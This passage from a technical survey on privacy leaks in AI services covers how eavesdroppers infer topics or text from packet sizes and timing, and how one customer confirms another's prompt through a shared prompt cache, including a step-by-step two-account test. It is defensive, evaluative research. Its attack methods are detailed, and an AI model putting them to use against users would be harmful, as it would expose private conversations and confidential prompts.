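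Sun and Xiao's definition of a secure service therefore covers everything that the observer's accounts can see within a fixed budget of requests. The total variation distance must stay below a set limit whatever the other customers are doing, even if they are doing nothing, since an attacker can wait for a quiet moment.

### From confirming a text to guessing it

For a text with only a few plausible versions, such as a form with one blank, Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how often an observer can guess the contents:

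chance of a right guess ≤ *m* + (1 − *m*)*T*

Here *m* is the largest prior probability, which is the probability of the most likely candidate before the observer sees anything. *T* is an upper bound on the total variation distance between what the observer sees under any two candidates. With four equally likely candidates and *T* = 0.2, the limit is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40.

An observer who learns nothing can still guess the most likely candidate and be right with probability *m*. When the truth is some other candidate, what the observer sees can raise their chance of guessing correctly by at most *T*.

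*T* can be derived from an advantage by treating a swap between two candidates as two steps. The first step replaces one candidate with fresh text that nobody has sent, and the second replaces the fresh text with the other candidate. Each step is a two-world test. If the advantage in such a test is at most ε, then *T* is at most 2ε for one blank and 2*d*ε for *d* blanks. The hospital's threshold of 10 percentage points corresponds to ε = 0.1 and *T* = 0.2, so an observer with four equally likely candidates might be right up to 40% of the time. With 100 equally likely diagnoses, the limit is 21%, compared with 1% by guessing.

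The proof assumes that the candidates have the same length, that the blanks line up with the cache's blocks, and that the service uses the content only to look it up in the cache. Most importantly, ε must bound the advantage of every possible decision rule. If the testers use the advantage of the one rule they tried, the result is no longer a guarantee.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret, on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a secret *s* and an observation *x*,

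*I* = Σ *p*(*s*, *x*) log₂ ( *p*(*s*, *x*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*x*)) )

In the three-delay example, suppose the text is in the cache half the time. Before the probe, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is cached. A short delay raises the probability that it is cached to 75%, a medium delay leaves it at 50%, and a long delay lowers it to 17%. The observer's remaining uncertainty averages 0.82 bits, so the probe reveals 0.18 bits on average.

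Bits are most useful for estimating how many probes an attacker needs. Yan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Mirage* that a cache probe reveals at most a few bits, while a secret worth stealing usually contains many more, so the attacker has to try many different continuations of the same opening. A random six-digit number contains about 20 bits. If each probe could settle any yes-or-no question, 20 probes would be enough. But if a probe can only confirm one complete guess, then on average the first probe reveals about 0.00002 bits and the attacker needs about half a million guesses.

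Average leakage can be low even when the harm is serious. If one conversation in 10,000 is about HIV, a detector that is never wrong would expose every patient who discusses it. Yet it would reveal only about 0.0015 bits per conversation on average, because any given conversation was already almost certain to be about something else.

### How many measurements are enough?

Suppose a cached prompt makes the reply start 51 ms sooner on average, but other traffic makes individual delays vary with a standard deviation of 200 ms. The testers take *n* measurements with the prompt cached and *n* without, and compare the averages. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a leak when there is none, and want the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real leak of this size, to be 95%.

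The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. If there is no leak, the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the testers draw their line there. For a real difference Δ to cross the line 95% of the time, it must lie another 1.645 standard errors beyond it. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.645 + 1.645)² σ²/Δ² = 2 × 3.29² × 200²/51² ≈ 333

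The testers need about 333 measurements per condition, so the hospital's 400 trials per world would be enough. If the difference were half as large, they would need four times as many measurements, or about 1,330. In some of Sun and Xiao's runs on a busy server, the median difference in the probe's own delay was only 1 to 16 ms, against a standard deviation of 43 to 91 ms. For those runs, the same formula gives between about 160 and about 180,000 measurements per condition.

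If the testers stop at 30 measurements per condition, the standard error is about 52 ms, roughly as large as the leak, and their power is only 26%. They would report "no leak" 95% of the time if the service were sound and 74% of the time if it leaked. These rates are so close that the report is very weak evidence that the service is sound. With 333 measurements per condition, the rates are 95% and 5%, so a null result is fairly strong evidence against a leak of 51 ms or more, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

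A more informative report gives the largest difference consistent with the data. If the two averages were identical, 30 measurements per condition could not rule out a leak of up to about 85 ms, and 333 could not rule out one of up to about 25 ms.

The calculation assumes that each measurement is independent of the others, but congestion on the server can delay twenty replies in a row, and those twenty provide little more information than one. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a timing leak that an earlier tool had reported in the encryption library mbedTLS and that researchers could not confirm by reading the code. It found strong correlation between measurements, which had probably caused a false alarm. Its method allows for such dependence and uses a short pilot run to estimate how many measurements the full test will need. This estimate is useful for testing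 a live service, where rate limits and intrusion alarms restrict how many requests testers can send.

### The t-test in hardware assessment

People who test encryption chips have a standard routine for comparing two sets of measurements, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The tester records the chip's power use or electromagnetic field while it processes a fixed input, and again while it processes random inputs. Each recording, or trace, contains thousands of points in time. At each point the tester computes Welch's *t*,

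*t* = (mean₀ − mean₁) / √(*s*₀²/*n*₀ + *s*₁²/*n*₁)

where *s*² is the variance of each set and *n* the number of traces in it. If |*t*| exceeds 4.5 at any point, the tester declares a leak. According to *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on removing leaks from cryptographic code, the 2016 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 builds on this method. *Rosita* (2019), an earlier paper on the same subject, describes the procedure in that edition: the tester picks two fixed inputs and compares each with random ones.

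The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2024), which has updated test methods, covers cryptographic modules, the components that hold and use encryption keys. It describes its approach as "push-button", meaning repeatable tests of moderate cost on a closed box, and states that these tests provide low to medium assurance. It also states that attackers with more resources may succeed against a device that has passed, and it calls for a separate evaluation of each application for threats such as traffic analysis. If the encryption module in the hospital's server passed, the result would not show whether the server's packet sizes leak information.

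The 99.999% confidence associated with the 4.5 threshold is the chance that a single comparison stays below it when there is no leak, not the chance that the device is safe. *POLARIS* (2025), a paper on reducing power leakage, instead describes an implementation as protected with 99.999% confidence if |*t*| stays at or below 4.5. In the 51 ms example, 333 measurements per condition would give a *t* of about 3.3 on average, so a tester who used 4.5 would usually miss the leak and would need about 1,160 per condition for 95% power. *Rosita++* notes that a negative result covers only the fixed inputs and the number of traces in that test.

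The opposite error, a false alarm, becomes more likely when the tester compares as many as 20,000 points. Checking the results after every batch and stopping when they look conclusive makes it more likely still. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this on electromagnetic recordings of a chip running ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard. They labelled the recordings at random, so there was no leak to find. A single check at the end raised a false alarm in 0.0–4.7% of runs, depending on the set of recordings, and repeated checks did so in 2.7–12.9%.

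Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose a method that lets the tester check the results at any time. The tester bets imaginary money against the claim that there is no leak, choosing each stake from earlier data only. If there is no leak, the chance that the money ever grows to 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. The method needed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a test with a fixed end to detect weak signals. On clean recordings with strong signals, it stopped early, typically after 62 to 316 traces out of a budget of 4,096. All the recordings came from one device, so these ratios may not hold for a chatbot's reply times.

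The *t*-test has two further weaknesses for timing data. First, it compares only means. If replies take 300 ms in one world and either 200 or 400 ms in the other, the means can match even though an observer could tell the two apart immediately. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) explains this limitation and proposes a different test for leaks from neural networks. Second, the *t*-test works best on roughly normal data, but Dunsche and colleagues point out that software delays can follow almost any distribution. Their test compares quantiles, such as the delay that 90% of replies fall below.

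### Detectable differences and usable leaks

With enough measurements, a tester can detect almost any difference, including one too small to help an attacker. *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) warns that tests such as TVLA neither quantify a leak nor show whether anyone could exploit it, and recommends them only for a preliminary check.

Testers can reliably detect the 51 ms delay with 333 measurements per condition, but if the noise is normally distributed, an observer who sees one reply has an advantage of only 0.10. Averaging 100 independent replies would raise that advantage to about 0.80, but whether the observer can do this depends on the service. In a prefix cache, a second probe would find the observer's own copy, so the observer may get only one useful reading each time the victim sends the text.

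Testers can build this judgement into the test by choosing a difference Δ in advance that they consider negligible. The method of Dunsche and colleagues limits the risk of flagging any difference up to Δ, however much data it receives. The choice of Δ is contestable. Dunsche and colleagues tried the method on KyberSlash, a known leak of about 20 clock cycles in some encryption software. The test flagged the leak when they assumed that an attacker on a local network can detect a single cycle, but not when they followed an older view that nobody can exploit a difference of less than 100 nanoseconds. For an AI service, Δ should be based on the observer's budget and the harm of a correct guess.

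### Choosing a measure

| Decision | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone watching the network act on an alarm? | Precision at a stated recall | The base rate in real traffic; how many ordinary conversations the testers tried |
| Which detector deserves further work? | AUPRC | The share of targets in the test set |
| Can an observer tell several common classes apart? | Balanced accuracy | The list of classes; whether the test was closed-world |
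| Does the provider keep two customers apart? | One-shot advantage | The decision rule, the load on the service and the margin of error |
| Could someone guess a text with few plausible versions? | The guessing bound | The largest prior probability; the argument that ε covers every decision rule |
| How many probes would a long secret take? | Mutual information | The assumed probabilities of the secret |
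| Is there any difference to investigate? | A *t*-test, or a test with a negligible Δ | The number of measurements; the smallest difference they would probably have caught |

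## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted traffic?

An eavesdropper on the network path can often tell which of a few known questions a user asked, and can sometimes pick out conversations on one chosen topic. Recovering the text of a reply is harder, though researchers have partly done it. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests with prompts researchers wrote or selected, and accuracy usually falls when the prompts or the service change.

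### How a passive test works

The hospital's diagnosis test is passive, meaning the observer records traffic and sends nothing to the victim. The testers train a classifier on the sizes, times and directions of packets from conversations on known subjects, then run it on new recordings. Some researchers give a neural network the raw sequence of sizes and times. Pouryousef and colleagues instead compute 176 statistics for each recording, many of them about bursts (runs of consecutive packets in one direction).

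The split between training and test recordings is easy to get wrong. Suppose the testers send each of 50 questions 30 times and split the 1,500 recordings at random. Every question then appears in both the training set and the test set. A model that receives the same question twice often writes nearly the same reply, so the classifier can succeed by recognising replies it has already seen. This is a fair test of a chatbot that answers a fixed list of questions, because an eavesdropper could try them all beforehand, but it doesn't show that the eavesdropper can recognise a subject when a user words the question differently. To show that, the testers have to keep every repeat of a question in the same set.

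### From packet size to token length

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* demonstrates the simplest leak. The network company's engineers asked a model to "tell me something about portugal" and recorded the streamed reply. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the four-character token "Port". The second was 93 bytes long and carried the two-character token "ug". The other 91 bytes in each packet were wrapping, so an eavesdropper can find each token's length by subtracting 91 from the packet size. Some services send the whole reply so far in every message, so the eavesdropper subtracts the size of the previous message instead.

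An eavesdropper who knows only the token lengths is left with a huge number of possible texts. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the eavesdropper knows that the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete even this short sentence.

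Weiss and colleagues treated recovering a reply from its token lengths as a translation problem. They trained one language model to turn the token lengths of a reply's opening sentence into text. A second model did the same for each later sentence, using the guess at the previous sentence as context. The models produced several candidates for each sentence, and the attack kept the one with the highest confidence. This is easier because chatbots have a recognisable style and repeat stock phrases. An attacker can learn the style by signing up as a customer and collecting replies.

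Weiss and colleagues reported accurately reconstructing 29% of replies and inferring the topic of 55%. They found the token-length leak in 11 of the 16 services they examined, and possibly in three more. They demonstrated the attack on traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because several providers have since started padding their messages.

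When Cloudflare ran the researchers' code in 2024, it reproduced the included examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker can't check a guess against the real reply, and so wouldn't know whether a fluent reconstruction was almost perfect or matched only in its conjunctions.

### Timing

An eavesdropper can also learn from the time between packets. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, studied speculative decoding and related techniques, which produce predictable text faster than unpredictable text. They first checked commercial services for this difference in speed by timing the first 100 tokens of replies to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally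 fast on both. A preview version from January 2024 was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. The timing attack also became more successful with each release.

In the basic attack, a user asks for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, and the eavesdropper has to work out which. After training on 500 recordings, the eavesdropper was right 94.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested.

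Against Claude 3 Opus, the timing attack was at first right only 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps between packets did not always match the gaps between tokens. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so a packet's size showed how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr used the sizes to correct the timings, accuracy rose to 100%, so a tester who looked only at timing would have underestimated the leak.

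Telling apart two prompts that were chosen to behave differently is very easy. A harder test on ChatGPT's website used a classifier based on both sizes and times. It correctly distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. It also identified which of ten languages a reply was in 49% of the time with GPT-4 and 48% with GPT-4o, compared with 10% by chance. The topic test had only 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, so the classifier may partly have learned the questions rather than the topics, unless all repeats of a question were kept together in either the training or the test data.

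Longer conversations leak more information. The researchers simulated users who asked follow-up questions on open-source systems, and eventually distinguished medical conversations from programming ones in 89.5–99.8% of cases, depending on the speed-up technique.

### Recognising one topic

An eavesdropper who wants to find people discussing a forbidden subject only needs a detector for that subject and doesn't have to reconstruct replies. *Whisper Leak* tested this kind of detector. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft chose the legality of money laundering as their target. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times. For ordinary traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They did this for 28 models from the major providers, with the prompts in random order. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two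 prompts were identical, because a prefix cache might otherwise have changed the timing.

The split was sound in one important respect, in that it required the classifier to recognise new wordings. McDonald and Bar Or kept 20 of the 100 wordings, with all their repeats, out of the training data.

The attack usually worked. In the paper's results table, its AUPRC exceeded 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including 12 above 98% and one at exactly 98.0%. The paper's text instead gives 17 as the number above 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, when random guessing would have scored about 50%. Packet sizes carried most of the information for many models. With Mistral Large, for example, one type of classifier scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using times alone. The attack scored 82–84% on Google's Gemini models, even though two of them sent about 55 tokens at a time, so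 grouping tokens weakened the attack but did not stop it.

In the paper's projection to a 10,000-to-one ratio, precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models and still 100% at 50% recall for eight of them.

These projections are fragile. The table contains many values of 100% and none between 10.5% and 100%. This gap would be expected if the test set had contained about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm, scaled up to a ratio of 10,000 to one, would then lower precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%. So 100% seems to mean that the detector raised no false alarms on about 2,340 ordinary questions. True precision at 20% recall could then be as low as about 1.5%, compared with 7% if the test had used all 11,716.

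Microsoft acknowledges that the amount and variety of the data limit the projections, but still considers the attack a practical threat. *Whisper Leak* calls the results a lower bound. In a larger collection of 121,111 recordings from one model, the attack kept improving as the training data grew, and an eavesdropper could also use long conversations or several conversations from one user. However, the paper also says that network noise and more varied traffic could make the attack less accurate.

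The narrowness of the topic matters at least as much as the number of recordings. "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Is it a crime to launder money?" are almost the same question, and the replies probably begin almost the same way. A doctor's questions about HIV might concern test results, drug doses, pregnancy or a needle injury, and the replies would have much less in common. The ordinary questions were also easy to rule out, since a random sample from Quora probably contains few about related subjects such as tax fraud. *Whisper Leak* is therefore strong evidence that an eavesdropper can detect a particular question in unfamiliar wording, but weaker evidence that an eavesdropper can detect any question on a whole subject.

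### Speculative decoding

Padding every token to the same length would hide the lengths but not the number of tokens in a packet. With speculative decoding, that number rises when the text is predictable, so an eavesdropper can tell from the sequence of packet sizes which parts of the reply were easy to guess.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether this sequence identifies a question. They recorded replies to 50 medical questions, up to 30 times each for training and five more times each for testing. They tried four speculative-decoding schemes at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

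| Scheme | Where its guesses come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A datastore of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller language model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences that the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

At a higher temperature, the model words its reply differently each time, so the pattern of right and wrong guesses changes too. REST is an exception, perhaps because its guesses succeed more often and more consistently. The schemes ran with different language models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of their safety.

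Wei and colleagues ran the EAGLE test on a rented cloud machine, with the user more than 1,500 miles away, and compared packet sizes with the timing method of Carlini and Nasr. At the lower temperature, packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time and timing 14.4%. When they simulated a busy server, the accuracy of timing fell to 6.4%, but the accuracy of packet sizes didn't change, because a queue delays a packet without changing its length. Timing has given strong results on commercial services, but in those tests the eavesdropper had to choose between two prompts rather than fifty.

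Speculative decoding can also leak data to a customer, who sees the tokens themselves as well as how many arrive together. REST, one speculative decoding method, looks up the most recent words of the reply in its datastore and proposes the words that followed them there. If the main model accepts the proposal, several tokens arrive at once, and the customer learns that the datastore contains that phrase. Wei and colleagues asked for random paragraphs and collected 70,000 different sequences in three hours. When they asked the model to continue phrases that had already leaked, they collected 200,000. Their datastore held 120,000 publicly available conversations, but a company might fill its own with customers' chats or internal documents.

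### Which model, and what kind of task?

An eavesdropper may also want to know which model a company uses or what kind of work it uses the model for. The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues covers both. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions, for a total of 60,000 interactions. The prompts fall into six categories of ten: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests.

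The researchers divided the 60 prompts into five groups, trained the classifier on all the recordings from four groups and tested it on the 12 prompts in the fifth, then rotated the groups. The test prompts were therefore new to the classifier, but ten prompts per category is a small sample of what people might ask.

The abstract gives higher figures than the results section:

| What the observer guesses | Chance | Abstract | Results section |
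|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six prompt categories | 16.7% | 76.7% | 65.1% from all traffic; 67.4% from replies alone |
| Which of ten multi-agent tasks | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% |

The paper is also inconsistent about its multi-agent runs, in which several programs driven by language models work on a task together. The abstract reports 2,838 successful runs, while the description of the method reports 4,070, of which 3,970 produced usable recordings. The paper doesn't explain either discrepancy, though the abstract may describe an earlier version of the dataset. The figures in the results section are safer to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained them.

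The evidence that encrypted traffic can reveal which model is running is convincing, though limited. Two of the models shared an underlying network and differed only in later training, yet the classifier correctly identified 100% of the recordings from one and 96.7% from the other. It apparently used each model's writing style and the way the server sent the text, as well as the model's speed. An eavesdropper with recordings of the likely candidates could therefore identify a model whose name a company keeps secret.

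A classifier can use the length of a request as a shortcut to guess the prompt's category. In the test of prompt categories, the typical encrypted request was 1,388 bytes long in one category and between 77.5 and 283 bytes in the others. Using the requests alone, the classifier was right 51.7% of the time, perhaps mostly because of these differences in length. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the replies alone, and accuracy was 67.4%. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, probably because both need long answers in several steps.

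The ten categories of multi-agent task included fixing bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the category 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated the work, and 66.5% of the time when the agents exchanged messages directly.

### What agents give away

A single agent also produces more distinctive traffic than a chatbot because it searches the web, runs code or creates files while the user waits. Image generation, for instance, produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for the results and another for the summary.

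Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a tool called AgentPrint to exploit these patterns. It identified five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 specialised agents was in use, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.866 out of 1.

An eavesdropper who knows which agent someone uses can learn something about that person, since few people other than doctors regularly use a diagnosis agent. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the set of agents they use. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a success if the right group was among their tool's top three guesses. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. The tool succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are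 most relevant, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. The researchers also collected the agent preferences of 49 real people, for whom the tool succeeded 69.1% of the time.

The agent test favored the attacker because the researchers designed prompts that made each agent use its special functions. An email-writing agent that is asked a casual question about health answers in text, like any chatbot. Real users would probably send many requests like this, which would be harder to attribute to a particular agent. However, an attacker can wait for more traffic, and accuracy improved as more of a user's agents appeared in the record.

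### How far do laboratory results carry over?

Several of the studies also tested their attacks under harder conditions:

| What the researchers changed | What the observer had to identify | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded the test questions | One of 50 medical questions (Wei and colleagues) | 52–99.6% | 19–40% at best |
| Added instructions around each prompt | One of ten models (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 93.2% | 69.5% |
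| Raised the number of candidate models from 5 to 20 | The model (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Tested on agents that coordinated in a different way | One of ten tasks (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 83% | 52% |
| Included agents that were not in the training data | One of 50 agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Median F1 above 0.85 | Median F1 above 0.80 |

Adding candidates weakened the attacks only slightly. Changing the prompts or the way the system worked weakened them much more, although every attack stayed well above chance. The classifiers seem to learn much that is specific to their training conditions. This matters less to an eavesdropper who can train a classifier under the victim's conditions, for example with a login to the same application.

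Rewording is the most important of these changes for users' privacy, because real people don't choose from a list of 50 questions. Wei and colleagues also trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases, without using any knowledge of the test questions. It named a disease with symptoms similar to those of the disease in the question in 23–36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guesses. A language model judged which symptoms were similar, so these figures are rough. They suggest that an eavesdropper would learn something about the subject but be wrong about most individual patients.

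**Changing services.** A provider can unintentionally make an attack less effective by changing its service. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated the test over a month. The attack kept working against two Claude models and slowly got worse against GPT-4. Against GPT-3.5 it worked well until late in the month, then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An eavesdropper can respond by collecting new training data, or can store the victim's traffic and train on recordings made at about the same time. The hospital could measure how well an attack holds up over time by recording its test conversations a few weeks after its practice conversations.

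Pouryousef and colleagues ran fairly small models on their own server, which they didn't share with other customers. For the multi-agent runs, they captured the traffic inside the server, before it could cross a real network. Their setup also sent each piece of text as a separate message, which a commercial service may not do. The 2024 attacks by Weiss and by Carlini and Nasr used live commercial services, as did *Whisper Leak*, so these studies are better evidence about real deployments. But *Whisper Leak* collected all its data before the providers made changes in response, and it tested the connections that software uses, not a chatbot's website. A website can be harder to attack, as Carlini and Nasr found when they moved to ChatGPT's web page. Their original classifier was right less than 30% of the time there, and they had to replace it with a neural network.

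**Separating conversations.** Researchers usually record one conversation at a time, so they know where it begins and ends. An eavesdropper on a home network can partly isolate a conversation by using packet addresses to pick out the traffic to the chatbot provider. Isolating one is much harder on a connection that carries many people's conversations at once, such as the one between the hospital's server and its model service. But extra traffic can sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues identified agents more accurately when they included the other material that the page loaded.

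Researchers have had the same dispute about website fingerprinting. Pouryousef and colleagues cite several later studies on real traffic and changing networks as evidence that laboratory performance may not transfer directly. But in a 2026 Tor experiment by Shadbeh and colleagues, the attack remained accurate amid real traffic, at least at a base rate of about 9%. That history is a reason to distrust both laboratory scores and early failures in the field. It doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because the eavesdropper's task is different. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, which makes the task harder than recognizing a web page that looks much the same to every visitor. But a chatbot user's traffic normally shows which service they are using, whereas Tor hides which site a person is visiting.

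The researchers accept much of this criticism. Carlini and Nasr note that even their test with two topics is not fully open-world, since real users can talk about anything. Pouryousef and colleagues present their benchmark partly as a remedy, because earlier studies can't be compared directly when they use different data and assumptions. None of the studies followed real users through their ordinary conversations at a realistic base rate. Such a test would best answer the critics, but it would need volunteers who agree to share their conversations, because the researchers would have to know what the users were talking about.

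### Has anyone used these attacks maliciously?

None of these studies documents a malicious use. In March 2024, Cloudflare wrote that it had seen no malicious attacks exploiting the token-length leak, only the researchers' own testing.

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A passive eavesdropper sends nothing to the AI provider, so the provider's logs wouldn't show that someone was copying the traffic on a café's Wi-Fi or at an internet company. Governments and internet providers are best placed to do this because they already handle large amounts of traffic, and they have little reason to announce what they do with it. They could also record encrypted conversations now and classify them later, when they have a better detector.

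## Can one customer find out what another customer has sent?

One customer can sometimes find out what another has sent. If the two share a prefix cache, one can often confirm that the other recently sent a particular long text by sending the same text and timing the reply. Recovering a text that the observer can't guess takes many more requests, and researchers have mostly managed it on servers they ran themselves. An audit in late 2024 found seven commercial providers that shared a cache between customers on at least one model. Providers have since restricted this sharing, but many applications still send all their users' requests through a single account, so those users may still share a cache.

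### Why a match is noticeable

When the opening of a prompt is already in the cache, the model skips the work of reading it. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time this saves. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a match of *n* tokens saves

time ≈ *n* × 2*P* / *F*

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model and *F* is the number of operations the processor can do per second. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that can do 312 trillion operations per second, that is about 0.045 ms per token. Fetching the stored results takes less than a hundredth as long, so it hardly matters.

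At that rate, matching the hospital's 2,000-token system prompt would save about 90 ms. Matching one 16-token block would save only 0.7 ms, which ordinary network jitter can hide, so an observer can confirm a long text much more easily than a single word.

A fast reply shows that somebody sent a text with that opening, but not who. The observer also learns almost nothing from a match on a common opening such as "You are a helpful assistant". *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on real prompt datasets in which up to 30% of requests shared an opening with another user's request. But a match on two pages of a company's private instructions probably means that the company is using the service.

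### A test with two accounts

The hospital's plan requires hundreds of trials in each world. Anyone with two accounts with the same provider can run a quicker check, using the public self-test that obormot released in April 2026. One account plays the victim and the other the observer.

1. The tester writes a long secret prompt that nobody else would send. The victim account sends it about every ten seconds, each time with a different question at the end, which keeps it in the cache.
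2. The tester writes several candidate prompts, one of which is the secret, and pads them all to nearly the same number of tokens.
3. The observer account measures a baseline. It times some new random prompts, which must miss the cache, and some prompts that it has just sent, which should match.
4. The observer account sends each candidate once and records the time to first token.

The padding matters because the model can start responding sooner to a short prompt that misses the cache than to a long one that matches. The tester has to count tokens, not characters. A common rule of thumb is four characters per token, but obormot's secret prompt averaged six.

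For the main test, obormot rented one GPU and ran vLLM with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 619-token secret. In the baseline, the median miss took 120 ms and the median match took 69 ms. The candidates gave these results:

| Candidate | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| The secret prompt | 76 ms |
| Same company, different instructions | 133 ms |
| Same company, wrong rule for passing on complaints | 133 ms |
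| A different company | 136 ms |
| A writing tutor | 136 ms |

The reply to the secret started 57 ms sooner than the reply to any other candidate, and the other four started within 3 ms of one another. An earlier run on a laptop, with different software, was even clearer, at 45 ms for the secret and 268–276 ms for the rest.

A tester should compare the candidates with one another rather than with the baseline, which was less reliable. Candidates that missed the cache took 13–16 ms longer than the baseline's median miss on the GPU, and over 70 ms longer on the laptop. On the laptop, obormot set the cut-off for a match at half the baseline miss time. On the GPU, the same rule would have set the cut-off at 60 ms and rejected the true match.

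Anyone repeating the test should also choose the baseline texts carefully. The post describes the GPU baseline for a match as the secret prompt itself, "primed, then measured". If the observer account did the priming, it had already stored a copy of the secret before the real test began. This makes little difference on a server known to share its cache, but on a live service that keeps accounts apart, the test would falsely indicate a leak. Using a different text of the same length for the baseline avoids the problem.

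obormot suggests using a fresh key or waiting for the cache to clear before measuring the same candidate again. A fresh key won't help if the accounts share a cache, because the first probe's copy will still be there. It is safer to plant a new secret and start again. The test is worth repeating because, with five candidates, the right one would come first by chance one time in five.

The self-test ran a small model on one machine with little other traffic and took only five baseline samples of each kind. vLLM was also deliberately run without a cache salt, so the test doesn't show how many providers have the leak.

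### An audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Two such prompts almost never begin alike, so any match had to come from the researchers' own accounts and could not confirm what a stranger had sent.

To produce a match, the victim account sent a prompt 1, 5 or 25 times, and the observer account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. To produce a miss, the researchers sent a new random prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order. They first tested whether a provider cached prompts for a single user. If it did, they tested whether two users in the same organisation shared a cache, and then whether users in different organisations did.

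The researchers compared the timings with a one-sided, two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible delay, the test takes the share of attempted matches that were faster than that delay and subtracts the share of misses that were faster. The test statistic is the largest difference. The test doesn't require the delays to follow a particular distribution, which suits a busy network service. On those data, the statistic also equals the one-shot advantage of an observer who uses the best single cut-off.

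The audit detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), users in different organisations shared a cache on at least one model. At Azure and OpenAI, this was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, only users in the same organisation shared a cache, which matches the two companies' documentation.

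The signal was usually strong but imperfect. The area under the precision-recall curve was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it was 1.00 for Replicate. By ignoring doubtful cases, observers could identify a moderate share of the matches with near certainty.

Only three of the seven providers (Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate) showed sharing after a single victim request. Deep Infra and Lepton AI showed it after five, and the OpenAI and Azure embedding models after 25. Gu and colleagues suggest that the embedding services distributed requests at random across several servers with separate caches. A tester who sent the victim's prompt only once would have missed the sharing in OpenAI's embedding model. A user who sends a text once is safer for the same reason, but a system prompt is more exposed because it is sent with every question.

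The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce a difference as large as the one they measured less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, the difference has to be roughly 27 percentage points to meet that standard. A service with an advantage of 0.1, which the hospital would count as a leak, would almost certainly have gone undetected. The positive findings are therefore very reliable, but the nine providers with no detected caching could still have had a weaker leak.

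DeepSeek was one of those nine, and it did have a cache. Its replies included the number of prompt tokens that matched the cache. The researchers found no difference in the timings, but they used that field to confirm that they had produced matches and that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. Testers should therefore check the usage fields as well as response times.

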